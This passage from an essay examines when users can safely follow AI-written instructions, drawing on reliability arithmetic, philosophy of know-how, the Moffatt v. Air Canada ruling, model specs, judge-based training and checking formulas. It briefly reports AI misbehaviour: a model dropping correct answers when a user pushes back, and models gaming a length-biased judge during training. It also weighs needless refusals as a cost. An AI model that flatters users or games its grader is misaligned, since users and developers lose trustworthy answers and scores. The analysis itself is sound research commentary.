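Magnus concludes that it makes no sense to give a chatbot a single percentage for reliability. He is right if the figure is meant to cover everything the chatbot writes, but testing one version on one kind of task is still useful, particularly for choosing between models.

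Users' own records are usually too short to say much. Suppose someone has followed a chatbot's instructions n times without a failure, and that the tasks were similar and independent. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 successes, this is about 14%. Getting it down to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, and the company would probably have replaced the model before then. The calculation also assumes that the user noticed every failure, but users probably don't always notice when wheel nuts are tightened to the wrong torque.

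Expert opinion doesn't fully solve the problem either. Heersmink and colleagues compare chatbot users with laypeople judging an expert, for instance by the expert's track record, biases and standing among other experts. Users can't judge a chatbot well this way, partly because companies don't reveal which subjects its training data cover. Although a mechanic can vouch for one list of steps, Heersmink and colleagues argue that no expert can vouch for everything a chatbot will write.

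The trustworthiness of the people behind a chatbot matters most to its users when a new version replaces the old one. Last year's record is some evidence about this year's model if the company tests each version on the same tasks and tells people when the results get worse. Otherwise, the user is assuming that nothing important has changed. The mechanic's instructions over the phone can work even if the mechanic is untrustworthy, but the driver may need to trust somebody to have any idea whether they will work.

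### Can being told how give someone know-how?

Some people who follow instructions only want the job done, while others also want to learn how to do it. People disagree about whether instructions alone can teach them. Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, argues that knowing how to do something is not just a kind of knowing facts. One of his arguments is that if Bill knows how Obama will govern and tells Hannah, she knows it too, but if he knows how to ride a bike and tells her how, she still doesn't know how to ride one.

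In *Intellectualism and Testimony*, Cath replies with the example of a door that opens when someone enters 4359 and pulls the handle up. If Bill tells Hannah this, she knows how to open the door. She could already press buttons and pull handles, whereas she has never learned to balance on a bike. On Cath's account, being told a method is enough when the listener already has the abilities it requires.

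Peet argues in *Testimonial Knowledge-How* that someone who has never tied a knot can learn an overhand knot from a sentence or two, if they understand every step and can keep all the steps in mind at once. Peet thinks that telling beginners how to ride a bike seems to fail because the instructions describe sensations they haven't had, so they rarely understand them fully. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019) takes a similar middle position, that know-how is sometimes easy to pass on and sometimes hard.

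Changing a wheel involves both kinds of step. "Loosen the nuts before raising the car" is like the door code, but recognizing by feel that a nut is about to strip its thread comes only with practice. The beginners in the laboratory trial, who preferred YouTube to any single AI model, may have needed more help with the second kind.

Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, observes that people can learn a great deal from others without simply accepting what they say as true. This fits a user who doubts a chatbot's instructions for changing a wheel, tries them anyway and gets the spare on. The user may well learn how to change a wheel, but mostly by doing it.

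Peet argues that know-how gained from being told also depends on the speaker's reliability. In one example, a tourist asks a man the way to a composer's house. The man doesn't know, but he sends her to a red house he likes, which happens to be the right one. She will find the house, but Peet says she doesn't know how to find it, because her success is luck.

Cath describes a case that suggests the opposite. An author deliberately fills a manual with wrong instructions, but in one copy a printing error replaces the entry on changing a light bulb with a correct one. Cath thinks a reader of that copy knows how to change a bulb. Other philosophers are unsure or disagree.

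A chatbot resembles both examples if it writes a correct list but might have written a wrong one a minute later. If Peet is right, someone who follows the correct list may not know how to do the job, even though the wheel is on. This makes little practical difference to a driver who remembers the steps, since the method will work next time too, but it matters to one who plans to ask for a new list.

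Peet also distinguishes knowing a way to do something from knowing how one ought to do it. An IT worker may know how to remove malware only in a way that breaks the company's rules. Similarly, if a voter follows a chatbot's instructions for returning a neighbour's ballot in a state that forbids it, the instructions may work, but trying them wouldn't reveal that the voter had committed a crime.

So a user who completes a task without understanding it gets the result and can probably repeat it under the same conditions. That is enough for the door. With the wheel, understanding helps when the next car has a locking nut that needs a special key, or when the next list has its steps in the wrong order.

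### Who answers for wrong instructions?

The law doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot can be trustworthy, because it can hold the company responsible instead. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline responsible for a wrong procedure its chatbot had given. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family.

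The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel. As with the wheel nuts, the mistake was about the order of steps. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and didn't get the reduction. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

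The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline had given it negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

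It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The damages should have been 20 dollars higher, because the decision contains two mistakes in addition. People also make errors in step-by-step work.)

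The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Its decision did not depend on how often the chatbot was right. A good record might help a company show such care, but a customer who received a wrong answer would still have been misinformed. A user therefore has reason to ask about both the system's record, which affects the chance of a mistake, and the party responsible for it, which affects who bears any resulting loss.

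*Moffatt* is a limited guide to other cases. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. In a message to a legal discussion list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) describes it as low-level, with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot may not have used a large language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

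The facts were also unusually favourable to the user. Air Canada was describing its own policy to its own customer, and the tribunal based the duty of care on that commercial relationship. Asking a general chatbot about an airline's refund policy creates no such relationship with the airline, and the chatbot may be a free service that warns of mistakes. Its developer could argue that relying on it without checking was unreasonable, or point to its terms of use. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce the relevant part, so the tribunal never had to decide whether such terms would have protected the airline.

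Even a clear right to compensation helps only with some losses. Money can make up for an expensive ticket, but only poorly for an injured hand and not at all for a missed vote. The user also has to prove what the chatbot wrote. Moffatt had a screenshot of the reply, but the doctors in the bromide case had no such record.

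## What should an AI do so that its instructions can be accepted safely?

Compensation can't restore the only copy of someone's photographs, so it is better if an AI's instructions prevent such a loss in the first place. Suppose that an external hard drive reports that a folder is "corrupted and unreadable", and its owner asks a chatbot how to get the files back. The chatbot might reply with this list:

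1. Connect the drive to a Windows computer.
2. Open Command Prompt as an administrator.
3. Type "chkdsk E: /f", using your drive's letter instead of E, and press Enter.
4. When the repair has finished, copy your files to another drive.

The command is real and often fixes this error. But it changes the drive before the owner has copied anything, which is a mistake GPT-5.4 sometimes made in the repair test. A safer version might look like this:

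*These steps are for Windows and a drive without encryption.*

*Has anyone dropped the drive, or is it clicking? If so, unplug it and stop here, because further use can destroy more data. A data-recovery firm may still be able to help.*

*You will need several hours and a healthy second drive, with free space of at least twice the first drive's total capacity.*

1. Copy the most important folders that still open to the second drive. Open a few of the copies to check that they work.
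2. Use a disk-imaging program to save a full copy of the old drive, called an image, on the second drive. If the program reports read errors, stop and ask a data-recovery firm.
3. Run a file-recovery program on the image, not on the old drive. Save what it finds to the second drive, and open some of the files.
4. Repair the old drive with "chkdsk E: /f" only after you have the files you need.

*Step 2 is the least certain, because the settings differ between imaging programs. Check them in your program's manual (link).*

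### Before the first step

The question about clicking comes first because the answer decides whether the owner should start at all. Users in the medical trial often left out necessary details, which is some evidence that such questions would help. But the trial didn't compare chatbots that ask many questions with ones that ask few, so it can't show how much asking helps.

A question is worth asking if:

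chance that the assumption is wrong × harm if it is wrong > cost of asking

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the drive has physical damage, and that losing the files would be as bad for the owner as losing $1,000. The expected loss is $50, which easily justifies a question that takes ten seconds to answer. The version of Windows matters much less, because the owner will soon notice if a menu looks different. The AI can just state which version it is assuming.

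An AI should state prerequisites at the start of its instructions because some tasks are hard to abandon halfway. There is only indirect evidence that stating them helps. People carried out requests written by language models more successfully when they also had reference information about the task. That information filled gaps in what people knew before they began, though it wasn't a list of prerequisites.

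### In the steps themselves

The safer version puts copying before repairing, so the owner loses much less if the repair fails. The strongest evidence for this order is how the command works. *TanCRAFT* adds a little evidence from assembly work, where people succeeded more often when the system warned them before a mistake than when it reacted afterwards. But some tasks have no reversible first step. For example, someone cutting a worktop can only measure again before cutting.

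The safer version also describes what the owner should see after most steps. Blind participants in *Lost in Instructions* complained that instructions often lacked this information. The study didn't test a remedy, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. But a model that writes a wrong step may also write a wrong expected result to match it, and the user would then take the mistake for success.

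A note about one doubtful step is more useful than a general disclaimer because the user knows which step to check, but the model has to mark the right one. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when one answer was right and another wrong, the models had more confidence in the right one about three-quarters of the time. If the same were true of steps, a ten-step list with one wrong step would contain on average about two correct steps that the model rated as more doubtful than the wrong one (9 × 0.25 ≈ 2.3). A chatbot that marked only its least certain step would therefore often mark a correct one. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the experiments used old models and measured confidence in whole answers. Showing people uncertainty also doesn't always make them more accurate.

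A link works best beside the step it supports, because the user can then check one setting instead of reading a whole manual. Kim and colleagues found that links helped people reject wrong answers, although most people never opened one. They didn't test where to place links in a procedure.

In the repair test, models sometimes left out battery warnings and the points at which the user should stop. Rahman and colleagues graded only text, so the test can't show whether people would obey a clear instruction to stop. A visible sign, such as a swollen battery, is probably a better signal to stop than "if you don't feel confident", because a beginner who doesn't know the danger may feel confident.

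### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI tells them to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question, much as in the formula above. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing that it is ibuprofen.

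Sometimes a model can't ask a clarifying question. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants a program translated into JavaScript and will accept only code in reply. The model should write the code and add a comment stating where it assumes the program will run. The line about Windows and encryption in the hard-drive instructions serves the same purpose.

OpenAI wants a model to express doubt whenever the doubt should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking treats an answer as a single unit, but a procedure can contain nine solid steps and one doubtful one. A disclaimer on the whole list hedges the nine solid steps too. OpenAI also allows a model to put a qualifier next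 to the doubtful part, which suits procedures better.

Two of OpenAI's detailed rules suit procedures less well. The first is that a model should leave out inessential details it is unsure of. That is sensible for a biography, but a model that wrongly considers a torque value inessential would write "tighten the nuts firmly" instead of giving the value. The second is that a model should use round figures or ranges for uncertain numbers. "More than 100 species" is a good answer about ice-age extinctions, but an approximate ballot deadline could cause someone to miss the vote.

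When an AI isn't sure of an exact value, it should say so and tell the user where to find it. OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for the MD5 hash of "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a kind of digital fingerprint that a program can compute from any text. The model should admit that it isn't sure of the hash and recommend a tool that computes it. A chatbot can likewise refer a driver to the car's handbook for a torque value.

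OpenAI also tells models to prefer reversible actions, make backups before irreversible ones and do a trial run where possible. For example, a model asked to clean up an inbox should offer to archive old promotional messages instead of deleting them. This rule mainly covers the model's own actions. Under the honesty rules, a model should be open about possible side effects of its advice as well as its actions, so a model that recommends the repair command should mention the danger to the files. But the backup rule would protect the owner more if it also covered steps a person carries out.

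The rules on questions and uncertainty are guidelines, the lowest of OpenAI's five levels of authority, so a business that builds a repair app on an OpenAI model can tell it to answer briefly and not ask questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision of the document clarifies how models should handle false premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes matter for how-to questions because people do ask how to do things that can't be done.

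*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It generally favours good judgement over fixed rules, partly because training a model on a narrow rule can have wide effects. In the document's example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to put avoiding blame ahead of helping. A rule to end every repair answer with "consult a professional" could have the same effect.

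But Claude's constitution accepts that clear rules make sense when mistakes are so serious that predictability becomes critical. That makes a good case for a few fixed rules about instructions, such as requiring any answer about opening a phone to include what to do if the battery is swollen. Anthropic could add such rules under the constitution, which allows it to give Claude separate guidelines on specific matters such as medical advice.

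### How well do models follow these rules?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its models always behave as it wants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly descriptive and partly a target. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and promise to be open about the differences. According to a set of outside notes, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic has an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence that covers seven themes, one of which is honesty, including calibration. Even a good honesty score wouldn't show how often Claude asks which model a phone is before explaining how to open it.

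Some indirect evidence from other tests is unfavourable. OpenAI tells its models not to change a factual answer just to agree with the user, yet GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when Saadat and Nemzer asked "Are you sure?" OpenAI also wants models to look things up or express doubt when they aren't confident, but in the voting test, GPT-5.5 gave Arizona's old deadline even though it had web search.

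The Arizona mistake doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 broke the rule, because a model can be confidently wrong. A rule about expressing doubt helps only if the model is less confident when it is less accurate. The repair test isn't a fair check of the rules either, since the models weren't free to ask for more information. A better test would give models how-to requests with an important fact missing and count how often they ask for it. It would also include complete requests, to count unnecessary questions.

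### Training for valid procedures

Developers can also train models to write better steps. Chang and colleagues did this with three small models, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Their method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several procedures for the same goal, and How2Judge grades each one. The training then compares each score with the others in the group:

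advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes eight procedures and two of them pass. A pass scores one and a failure scores zero, so the average is 0.25. The two that passed each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6, so training makes text like the two that passed more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the judge's grades provide no training signal for that goal.

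Chang and colleagues trained three models on 100,000 procedures that covered the same 14 topics as How2Bench but were chosen to be unlike the procedures in that test. All three models had improved after 1,000 training steps.

| Model | Valid-plan rate before | Valid-plan rate after | Average change on 12 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | +0.52 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | +0.06 points |
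| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3% | 37.9% | +1.05 points |

The other tests covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The models did slightly worse on some of them, but there was no general decline.

The training also rewarded procedures for using the required format and for being about as long as the reference. Without the length reward, the models wrote procedures 1.34 to 1.53 times as long as the reference and their scores rose sharply, probably because How2Judge tends to favour longer text. A developer who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the advice had improved.

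With length controlled, the gains remained when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading. Gemini's grades are stronger evidence, because How2Judge was trained on GPT-5's. But nobody carried out the new procedures. How2Judge passes about one in five procedures that people consider faulty, so some of the gain could come from models learning to make the kinds of mistakes it misses.

Training the models to imitate the reference procedures didn't help those that could already follow instructions. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because imitation rewards matching one particular text, while the judge can accept any procedure without a critical failure. They also applied reinforcement learning to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in its initial training on text. It added only 3.6 points to a version saved a tenth of the way through, but 20.3 points to the final one. This suggests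 that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model use what it has already learned, so it probably wouldn't teach a model a new ballot deadline.

More than half of each model's procedures still failed after training, and all three remained well below GPT-5's 68.0%. A stronger model has fewer mistakes to correct, so it may gain less from training.

This kind of training also does little to teach most of the safer behaviours. Chang and colleagues rewrote each goal to be as specific as possible, so the models rarely had any reason to ask a question, and the required format, an exact number of one-sentence steps, left no room for one. A link or a stopping point would earn no reward unless the judge considered it essential, and the extra words could lower the reward for length. To teach these behaviours, developers would need some requests with a missing fact and a judge that rewards the model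 for noticing it.

### Can an AI watch the work and catch mistakes?

An AI that sees the work could check the result of each step itself. *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?*, a paper listed at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tests this with models that can process video as well as text. It uses CaptainCook4D, a collection of videos of people following recipes, sometimes with mistakes. The model must give instructions, recognise when the cook has followed them, and warn of mistakes, all in real time. The test marks when each mistake becomes visible so that the model's timing can be checked.

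The leading models struggled. They are probably more than a year old, because papers for the conference were due in autumn 2025, so current models may do better. The small headset studies had better results but covered only a few tasks.

In *ProMQA*, an earlier test with the same videos, the user asks the questions. Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2024) wrote its 401 questions with the help of a language model, and 306 of them are about missed steps or what to do next. In one example, a cook making hot chocolate microwaves the milk for two minutes instead of one and then forgets the sugar. People answered the questions reasonably well, but the leading models of 2024 did much worse.

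A good answer also depends on whether the cook can still fix the mistake. Hasegawa and colleagues distinguish suggestions, such as adding the forgotten sugar now and mixing again, from advice to start over, for example when someone has filled the mug with water instead of milk. The same distinction matters during a repair, because trying to rescue a job that can't be saved may do further damage.

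Mistakes can be hard to see on video. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) points out that hands often hide them and that the only sign may be a small change in an object. The AI also has to ignore harmless differences, such as chopping the onion before grating the cheese. A camera can't show the torque of a wheel nut, though it could show whether the driver used a torque wrench.

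Another obstacle is a shortage of realistic mistakes to train and test on. Loginova and Keller therefore added artificial ones to recordings of people doing a task correctly. They sorted mistakes into five types: leaving out a step, adding one, replacing one with another, changing the order, and doing the right step in the wrong way. In one example, someone fitting a bicycle wheel positions it wrongly in the fork, then notices and repositions it before tightening the nuts. They added 102 mistakes and 27 corrections across 50 recorded tasks, using AI-generated video for the changed parts.

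Psychological research suggests that people forget steps more often towards the end of a task, when their attention drops. In a wheel change, the last important step is to tighten the nuts fully after lowering the car, when the job already looks finished. An AI without a camera could still ask about that step before the driver leaves.

False alarms add up quickly in live guidance. The recipes in *ProMQA* average about 14 steps. If a system wrongly reported a mistake in 5% of correct steps, and these errors were independent, about half of all perfect attempts would include at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%). After a few false alarms, a cook might reasonably start ignoring the system.

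### What the safer behaviours cost

The safer hard-drive instructions are about five times as long as the first list. Most of the extra words are useful, but length can make people too confident in an answer. A user in a hurry may skip to step one and miss the question about clicking.

OpenAI reports that a February 2026 update made ChatGPT put the most important information first more reliably when answering how-to questions, a March update reduced unnecessary caveats, and a May update produced fewer overly long answers in practical help tasks. These changes could make instructions safer if the crucial warning now comes first, or more dangerous if they also removed some necessary warnings. OpenAI's notes give no figures on either effect.

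Asking questions takes time, and users seem to care about speed. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long one of its models spent thinking at some settings because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. A chatbot can limit the delay by asking its question and giving the safe first steps in the same reply, as in the hard-drive example. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI recommends doing both when feasible.

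Too many warnings can also make each one less effective. OpenAI similarly notes that constant requests for approval from AI agents "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". If every recipe comes with a warning about hot pans, people may learn to skip warnings and miss the one about home-canned vegetables.

A needless refusal avoids bad advice but leaves the user without help. The driver may pay for a tow truck or turn to a worse source. Since September 2025, OpenAI's rules have favoured "safe completion", which aims for more helpful and transparent answers near the limits of what a model may do. For example, a chatbot could explain how to inspect and clean a phone's charging socket but send the owner to a technician if the battery is swollen. Askell and colleagues likewise don't want Claude to refuse whenever it is in doubt.

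An AI should put protective steps first in every procedure, since this adds little or no text. It should also state the expected result of a step wherever a hidden failure would spoil later steps, which takes only a few words. Questions and stopping points take more of the user's time and effort, so the AI should keep them for tasks where a wrong assumption could cause injury or a loss that is hard to reverse, and mostly leave them out of something like a pancake recipe.

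## When should a user accept a set of AI instructions?

A user can't control how an AI writes its instructions but can still decide whether to follow them. The case for accepting them is strongest when seven conditions hold:

1. There is evidence that the AI is reliable on this kind of task.
2. The procedure has not changed recently.
3. The AI has the particulars of the case.
4. An error would show before it did harm.
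5. The user can undo the steps.
6. The user would recognise a bad result.
7. No better source is available at a similar cost.

A pancake recipe may meet all seven conditions. Most other tasks fail at least one, so a user also needs to know which ones are not essential.

### What each condition adds

A published test, such as the one on US voting rules, can provide evidence that an AI system is reliable on a particular kind of task. Without such a test, a cautious user can assume that a fifth to a third of procedures have a critical failure, roughly the rate human graders would have found in GPT-5's How2Bench answers.

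A good record is less useful when the rules have just changed. Laura Carrubba, who teaches accounting at George Mason University, told Quartz that recent changes to US tax law made her nervous about people asking ChatGPT how to report overtime or tips. According to CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, an Adobe poll found that 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier.

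Old-fashioned tasks can change too. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026) warns that older ways of preserving food may not meet today's safety recommendations. Ingredients can also change. Ohio State University's *Safe at home* reports that shops sometimes sell vinegar with 4% acidity near the canning supplies, although only 5% vinegar is safe for canning. A recipe that calls only for "vinegar" may have worked for years but be unsafe with the 4% kind.

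The AI also needs the facts of the user's case. A tax expert quoted by WVU Today (2026) points out that AI tools may not have enough information to reach the right conclusion for a particular taxpayer. Human advisers have the same problem. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone* (2026) reports that auditors listened to calls to the US tax agency and found that some answers were inaccurate because staff hadn't asked enough questions. A user can ask the chatbot which facts would change its steps, though it may not list them all.

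Two of the conditions together determine how likely a user is to notice a failure in time:

chance of noticing in time = share of failures that show in time × chance that the user recognises one that shows

If half of all failures show in time and the user recognises 40% of those, the user has a 20% chance of catching a failure in time. If either number is zero, the user catches none. The toxin that causes botulism in home-canned food is tasteless, odourless and invisible, so even an experienced cook can't detect it. A swollen phone battery is easy to see, but that only helps an owner who knows it is dangerous.

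A mistake does less harm if the user can undo it. Many procedures are easy to reverse up to a certain point and much harder afterwards, so a good time to stop and check is just before that point. For example, *How to use AI this tax time* (Szmajda, 2026) suggests that Australians answer five questions about their tax return just before they press "lodge".

Finally, a better source is one that is more likely to be right about the case, though using it may take time as well as money. Australians with worrying symptoms can call a registered nurse for free at any hour, according to healthdirect's *Using AI to better understand health information*, so a chatbot is rarely their best choice. Other people have no such service. Robert Wachter, a doctor quoted in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), considers AI advice "substantially better than nothing" and better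 than advice from a second cousin.

### Which conditions are necessary

A user should accept AI instructions only if no better source is available for similar time, effort and money. This is the only condition that is necessary in every case, and it is almost true by definition, because a user who has such a source should use it instead.

Being able to undo the steps can make up for almost any other weakness in the case for accepting them. Someone changing a phone's notification settings can safely try instructions from a chatbot with no track record, because the worst result is a few wasted minutes. But a step can have effects that remain after the user reverses it. A taxpayer who pastes a tax file number into a chatbot can delete the conversation, but someone may have kept a copy.

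If a rule has changed recently, the user can take the doubtful deadline or amount from a current official page and keep the rest of the instructions. An official page can also compensate for a weak track record, although the user may then have to check so many steps that the chatbot saves no time.

An AI system's good track record is a poor substitute for being able to undo a dangerous step. If a mistake would do harm that the user values at $1 million, the chance of an unnoticed failure must be below 1 in 10,000 to keep the expected loss below $100. Showing this from a track record alone would take about 30,000 successes in a row. How2Bench has only 7,000 procedures, and its judge misses about one faulty procedure in five.

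A user should accept a step that could do severe and permanent harm only if the AI has the relevant facts and the user has confirmed the step with a source independent of the AI.

### When a check is worth making

For less serious harm, the user can compare the cost of a check with the loss it would prevent. Let q be the chance that the procedure has a critical failure, d the chance that the user notices it in time, and L the loss if not. A check costs c and catches a share r of the failures that the user would otherwise miss. Then:

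expected loss without the check = q(1 − d)L

expected loss with the check = q(1 − d)(1 − r)L + c

The check is worth making when it lowers the expected loss, which is when:

q(1 − d)rL > c

This assumes that a failure does no harm if the user notices it in time or the check catches it. The numbers in the two examples below are invented.

| | Photographs on a failing drive | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
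| Chance of a critical failure (q) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of noticing it in time (d) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss if not noticed (L) | $1,000 | $10 |
| Share of remaining failures caught (r) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expected loss without a check | $80 | 50 cents |
| Loss that a check would prevent | $56 | 35 cents |
| Expected loss that remains | $24 | 15 cents |

If an hour of the user's time is worth $20, the owner of the photographs should be willing to spend almost three hours on the check, and the cook about a minute. Reading the imaging program's manual is therefore well worth the time, but comparing the recipe with three others isn't, unless the cook enjoys it.

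The value of r depends on which failures the check catches. Rereading a list may reveal that two steps contradict each other, but r is low because the user would probably have noticed that while doing the work. Looking up the waiting period for an apartment sale has a high r because nothing else in the process would reveal that the instructions had left it out.

A check is also worthless if no result would change what the user does. A driver at the roadside without a torque wrench gains nothing by confirming the exact torque. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents that act on stored information. Its example is a delivery address that an agent saved 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked to send routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable, even though the address is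 equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

The formula leaves out the user's limited time and patience. *PA-User* (2026) includes them in a simulation of people reading AI-written content. The simulated users accept, verify or discard each item according to their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. The simulation models what people might do, but it doesn't show that they choose well. Real users can't check everything either, so it makes sense to apply the formula to individual steps and start with the check that prevents the most loss per minute. In the hard-drive instructions, that probably means checking the repair command first.

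### When a check is not enough

The owner of the photographs still faces an expected loss of $24 after the check. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Suppose a data-recovery firm charges $300 and has a 1% chance of losing the photographs, and the check takes $10 worth of the owner's time. The best choice then depends on how much the photographs are worth.

| Value of the photographs | Choice with the lowest expected cost |
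|---|---|
| Less than about $180 | Follow the instructions without a check |
| About $180 to $20,000 | Check the instructions, then follow them |
| More than about $20,000 | Pay the firm |

For photographs worth $1,000, checking the instructions and going ahead has an expected cost of $34, compared with $310 for the firm. Above about $20,000, the firm has the lower expected cost, because its chance of loss is 1%, compared with 2.4% after the check, and that difference outweighs its fee.

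Wang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. As the possible harm grows, the best choice can move from going ahead to checking and then to declining. If the check is imperfect, then above some level of harm even a favourable result can't justify going ahead, so the user should decline without checking.

They also built a program that applies these ideas and tested it on simulated tasks. An agent that never checked had a harmful-action rate of 66.7%. Checking everything lowered that to 23.7%, and the new program lowered it to zero with less checking. But the program let only 44% of the proposed actions go ahead, so much of its safety came from not acting, which is a drawback when the user needs the job done. The tests covered agents with outdated memories, so the percentages don't apply to people following instructions.

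A user who declines AI instructions usually turns to another source, which can also be wrong. In 2025, a US government watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), sent staff to walk-in IRS offices to ask simple tax questions. *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that employees gave incorrect guidance on 28 (46%) of the 61 visits in which they helped the inspectors. Of the 200 recorded phone calls TIGTA sampled, 14 (7%) contained inaccurate information.

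These figures don't show that the phone line is more than six times as reliable as the offices. The inspectors asked only three questions, and 20 of the 28 wrong answers were to one of them, about how to recover a share of a refund that had gone towards a spouse's old tax debt. Many of the phone calls were about the caller's own account. The figures also don't show that a chatbot would do better, because TIGTA didn't put the same questions to one.

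They do show that asking the tax office isn't a complete safeguard. IRS employees are supposed to use a reference tool that generates an answer based on questions about the taxpayer's situation, and TIGTA recommended that the scheduling software prompt them to use it. A taxpayer who can understand the official written guidance may do better with it than with an employee's quick answer.

### A certificate for a single recommendation

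The decision rule requires an estimate of q, but published tests give only averages over many procedures. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a reliance certificate for examining one recommendation at a time. The certificate is meant for questions with no answer key, and it records whether a model's recommendation survives four tiers of tests, labelled T0 to T3.

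To see how the tests could work, suppose the owner of the hard drive asks whether to copy the files at home or take the drive to a recovery firm, and the model recommends copying at home.

| Tier | What the tester changes | Example | Result if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | Ask the same question ten more times | No warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | Name the firm first, or ask which option is worse | No warrant |
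| T2 | The case becomes narrower | The drive is clicking | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | The case becomes broader or shifts to a related one | A phone that won't turn on | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets "strong warrant". With no warrant, the user should find out whether the recommendation has any basis. With conditional warrant, the user should find out which narrower case applies, for instance by listening to the drive. Basic warrant means the recommendation held up in every narrower case tested, but the user shouldn't extend it to other devices.

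Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on 100 either/or questions with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations received no warrant on 25 questions and strong warrant on 36, while those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, received no warrant on 81. For six of the seven models, people agreed more with one another on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant.

People can agree and still be wrong, so a smaller test with experts is more informative. It used 40 questions for which experts had set or reviewed the expected category in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's certificate matched that category 60% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-4.1 nano and about 25% for guessing. On the 30 questions for which the experts had a preferred option, every recommendation that passed T0 and T1 matched it, whichever of the six models made it. That is encouraging, but 30 questions are too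 few to establish a low failure rate.

The certificate can also reveal uncertainty that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Two models reported 100% confidence in their recommendations but changed them when asked again.

The certificate has serious limits when applied to instructions. The published version handles only choices between two options, so it could test a decision within a procedure but not a whole list of steps. It wouldn't reveal a missing step, because nobody would know to ask about it. A model can also be consistently wrong. Most models in the voting test gave Arizona's old deadline, and a model that had learned only the old rule could pass every tier. Vardi and Sedoc call a model "stubborn" if it gives strong warrant to everything, and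 suggest screening for such models before using the certificate.

Each certificate also takes about 30 extra queries, which is too many to type by hand but easy for software. A user could still do the easiest parts by hand, by asking again in a new chat with the options reversed and asking about a few special cases. If the recommendation changes, the user has learned something useful. If it doesn't, q is probably somewhat lower, but the user still has to consider the possible loss. Vardi and Sedoc agree that the certificate is not a rule for action, because the same result may be enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision and too little for a dangerous one.

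### What public and professional bodies advise

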